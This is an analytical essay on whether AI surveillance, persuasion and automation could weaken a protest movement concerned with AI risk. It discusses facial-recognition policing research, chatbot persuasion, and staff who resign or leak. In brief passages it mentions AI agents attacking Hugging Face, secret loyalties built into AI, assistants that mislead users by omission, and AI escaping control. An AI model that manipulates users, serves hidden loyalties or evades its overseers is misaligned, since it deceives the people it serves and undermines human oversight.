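The best evidence that AI already helps governments suppress protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). The title describes a government that AI helps keep in power and that pays for more AI as a result. They collected news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software.

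When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, local police contracts for facial recognition software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Police showed little sign of buying more before the unrest began.

Finding out whether the software worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show the most unrest in the places with the most AI. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. They used a statistical program to find the conditions that best predicted unrest, such as combinations of thunder and rain on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether these conditions produced less unrest in areas whose police had already bought more AI.

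An additional standard deviation of police AI did reduce the effect of such weather, by about a quarter. Buying AI together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, although the cameras alone didn't reduce it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the results are less likely to just reflect how modern or well run each area was. Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, quotes Beraja saying the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest".

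The study also found direct evidence of AI replacing helpers. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. Such a department has fewer officers on the street who might refuse to arrest a neighbour, but more analysts who know whom the police are watching, and any one of them could leak a great deal.

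Areas with more AI may have differed from others in some way the researchers missed, because the amount of AI each area had bought, unlike the weather, was not effectively random. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the true reduction from AI alone could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. The researchers do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

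Chinese protesters also rarely have independent courts, opposition parties or a free press on their side, so the study can't show whether facial recognition would defeat a movement with such allies. It does show that AI can make quiet, preventive policing more effective. That kind of policing worked against the civil rights movement in Albany, Georgia, where reporters had little to photograph.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It argues that a government can imprison a disloyal official but can't frighten an AI agent, and that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. AI would also leave the government with more unemployed and angry citizens. The point about loyalty is only partly convincing, because a government that controls an AI system can simply retrain it. A government that bought its AI from someone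 else would be at more risk, since the seller might have built in other loyalties. Neither case would reassure the AI risk movement, which counts an AI that no government can command among the dangers it warns about.

### Are people too hard to manipulate?

Barnes also gives a reason to doubt that AI will become extremely persuasive. For most of human history, people who were easy to manipulate lost out to those who could manipulate them, so evolution should have made us fairly good at resisting anyone we have no reason to trust. If there were an easy trick for changing minds, somebody would probably have found it. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to learn how to control people's minds, with little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, despite huge spending on political campaigns.

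This reply works best against short encounters with strangers. Experiments have since found that a single conversation with a chatbot can change opinions substantially, but most of the change fades within months, and a hidden instruction in an everyday chatbot had hardly any effect. People also guard important beliefs more carefully than casual ones. For example, someone may change her mind about the details of an AI bill after ten minutes and still vote for the same party all her life.

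The reply is much weaker when the persuader is an assistant that someone has used for years. Evolution left us able to trust others, because people who trusted nobody could not have learned from their parents or worked with their neighbours. We trust those who have been useful and reliable, and an assistant can earn that trust honestly before its owner misuses it. Our ancestors also never met a persuader who had practised on millions of people.

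A company that used its assistant to mislead users about AI would risk losing their trust on everything else if they caught it. That gives the company a good reason to leave information out instead, which users seldom notice.

Barnes suggests that people could use other AI systems to detect and filter out manipulation. This could work well against crude propaganda, and even a general warning before a conversation makes a chatbot less persuasive. But somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. A filter trained to please its users would learn to block whatever they disagreed with, and a filter made by an AI company might classify warnings about AI as scaremongering. Barnes fears that even an honest attempt to make AI truthful would make its developers' current mistakes permanent. Independent groups could build and test filters for the AI risk movement, but these would not help protesters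 whom police had identified from photographs.

### Whether rival companies would get in the way

Competition between companies protects people from persuasion better than from force. If a company trained its chatbot to play down the dangers of AI, users could still ask a competitor's chatbot, and the competitor would have a commercial reason to expose the bias. The leading companies would all have to slant their answers the same way to mislead most of the public.

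The companies might do so without coordinating. Anthropic wants stricter rules than the donors to Leading the Future, so the companies would probably give different answers about a particular safety law. But they would all lose money if governments halted development altogether. A user who was told by three chatbots that a halt was unrealistic could conclude that three independent advisers agreed.

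A government that wants AI for surveillance needs only one willing supplier. Soon after Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, in general, competitors will displace companies and countries that hold back. Suppliers can also benefit. In the Chinese data, facial-recognition companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

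Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would make it harder for one company to plant a secret loyalty in an army's AI. It would protect protesters less if the government itself ordered a crackdown and every supplier had agreed to follow lawful instructions, because a government can change the law.

### Staff who refuse or leak

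AI companies still depend heavily on their researchers. Obsolete argues that these researchers are scarce enough to have real power over their employers, and that this explains why OpenAI was fairly open about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, since its staff might have turned against it if it had hidden the attack. That is a guess about OpenAI's motives, but Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash among employees, which also suggests that they have such power.

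Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the best recent example of what one employee can do. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he posted his warning about extinction after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares. This made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating AI's power in order to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

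Staff who remained at Anthropic supported Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These researchers evidently spoke out despite their shares and contracts.

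Timing explains much of the audience's size. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon, whose post passed 100 million views, with Jan Leike. Leike made much the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. By September, large majorities of Americans opposed data centres near their homes, so many people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post.

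Lichtenberg also suggests a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen with both true and false claims. A small accident may decide which post sets it off, so the next researcher to resign can't count on 100 million views.

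Coxon's case is weaker evidence of whether staff would refuse to help suppress critics. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so he exposed no wrongdoing. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said researchers at these companies see the dangers clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. If he is right, many people who think their work might kill everyone still do it, and some of them would surely go along with a slanted chatbot.

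Employees can have more influence if they act together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They did not threaten to stop working, though.

Allies who work at AI companies will probably lose bargaining power as AI does more of the research. A company that can't replace its researchers has to keep them happy, but one whose AI systems do most of the work could lose fifty people and hardly slow down. Employees' power to leak depends on what they have seen, not on how hard they are to replace. The man who copied Brown & Williamson's files was a paralegal whose employer could have replaced him within days. Automation threatens this power too, because an executive could give an AI system an instruction that no employee sees.

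The remaining staff may become more powerful for a while. If a few dozen people supervise thousands of AI agents, each person knows a lot and would be hard to lose. Researchers who want their employers to accept outside audits, or to record every hidden instruction given to a model, would do better to demand this now than to wait until the company no longer needs them.

### Whether binding rules could come first

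The AI risk movement doesn't need its allies' protection to last forever if it can win good laws while powerful actors still need people's cooperation. Facial recognition is already in use, and persuasive chatbots exist but have little effect in everyday life. Replacing most of a police force with AI would require robots as well as software, and governments would need years to buy them unless AI greatly speeds up manufacturing. AI persuasion will therefore probably become a problem for the movement before robot police do.

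Barnes pointed out that AI companions and assistants would need several years to spread and change people's views, so she concluded that persuasion matters mainly if AI progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, companies may never need to win over the public, because AI could become uncontrollable or make its owners enormously powerful before most people have formed an opinion. Fast progress also leaves legislators less time. Kokotajlo thinks the point after which nobody can reduce the risk could come well before any AI takes control.

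Legislatures can move faster on AI than they did on tobacco. Congress took eleven years after the first big smoking scare to require a warning label. California's law on the largest AI developers took effect less than three years after the heads of those companies signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. But the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure, which is much easier to win than a limit on what companies may build.

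A law passed early might not stay effective, because the state has to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect citizens to lose influence over the state as it comes to depend on AI companies for revenue. Oil-producing countries offer a rough comparison. Many governments funded by oil pay little attention to taxpayers, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a government's dependence on a single source of wealth if they predate it. However, Norwegian oil workers still had jobs and could strike, whereas workers replaced by AI could not.

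The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe may also stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could lead to strikes and hostile governments long before companies had replaced the workers who might strike. Those governments could then interrupt AI progress.

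The AI risk movement could use the same tools as its opponents. It has little money and few activists, so cheap research, writing and translation may help it more than they help a company that can already afford them. Johnston used an AI detection program to help expose Acutus, and some safety groups already use a chatbot to argue their case. Kokotajlo thought it improbable that the truth would win if every side had equally good tools, because he saw no sign that the internet had worked that way.

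The movement would also have two lasting disadvantages. It would have to rent its AI from the companies it criticises, which can use their newest models before anyone else and can close its account. It would also still need real people. A government can replace police officers with machines and still make arrests, but a movement that replaced its supporters with machines would have no votes to offer politicians, and reporters would rightly call it astroturfing.

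### What to watch for

Evidence that police can replace staff with AI and still control protest would support the argument from replaceable cooperation, particularly if it came from a democracy. Researchers could look for it by applying the method of Beraja and colleagues to American police departments, using purchase records and counts of local protests. The argument would also look stronger if an AI company lost a large share of its researchers over a safety dispute and still released its next model on time. A field experiment showing that a newer assistant shifted its users' opinions of AI regulation for months without their noticing would also support the argument, as would an audit showing that competing chatbots left out the same facts about AI's dangers. A long period without leaks would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that companies were behaving well or that nobody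 was left to report them.

Allies would look more reliable if secret campaigns run largely by AI kept coming to light within months, as Acutus did, and if the companies behind them faced consequences. It would be even better evidence if staff forced a company to abandon a plan after AI had taken over most of its research, or if courts stopped a government from using AI against lawful protesters and the government obeyed. For the movement itself, the best sign would be a law that limits what AI companies may build, protects employees who report dangers, and costs a company a great deal of money the first time a regulator enforces it.
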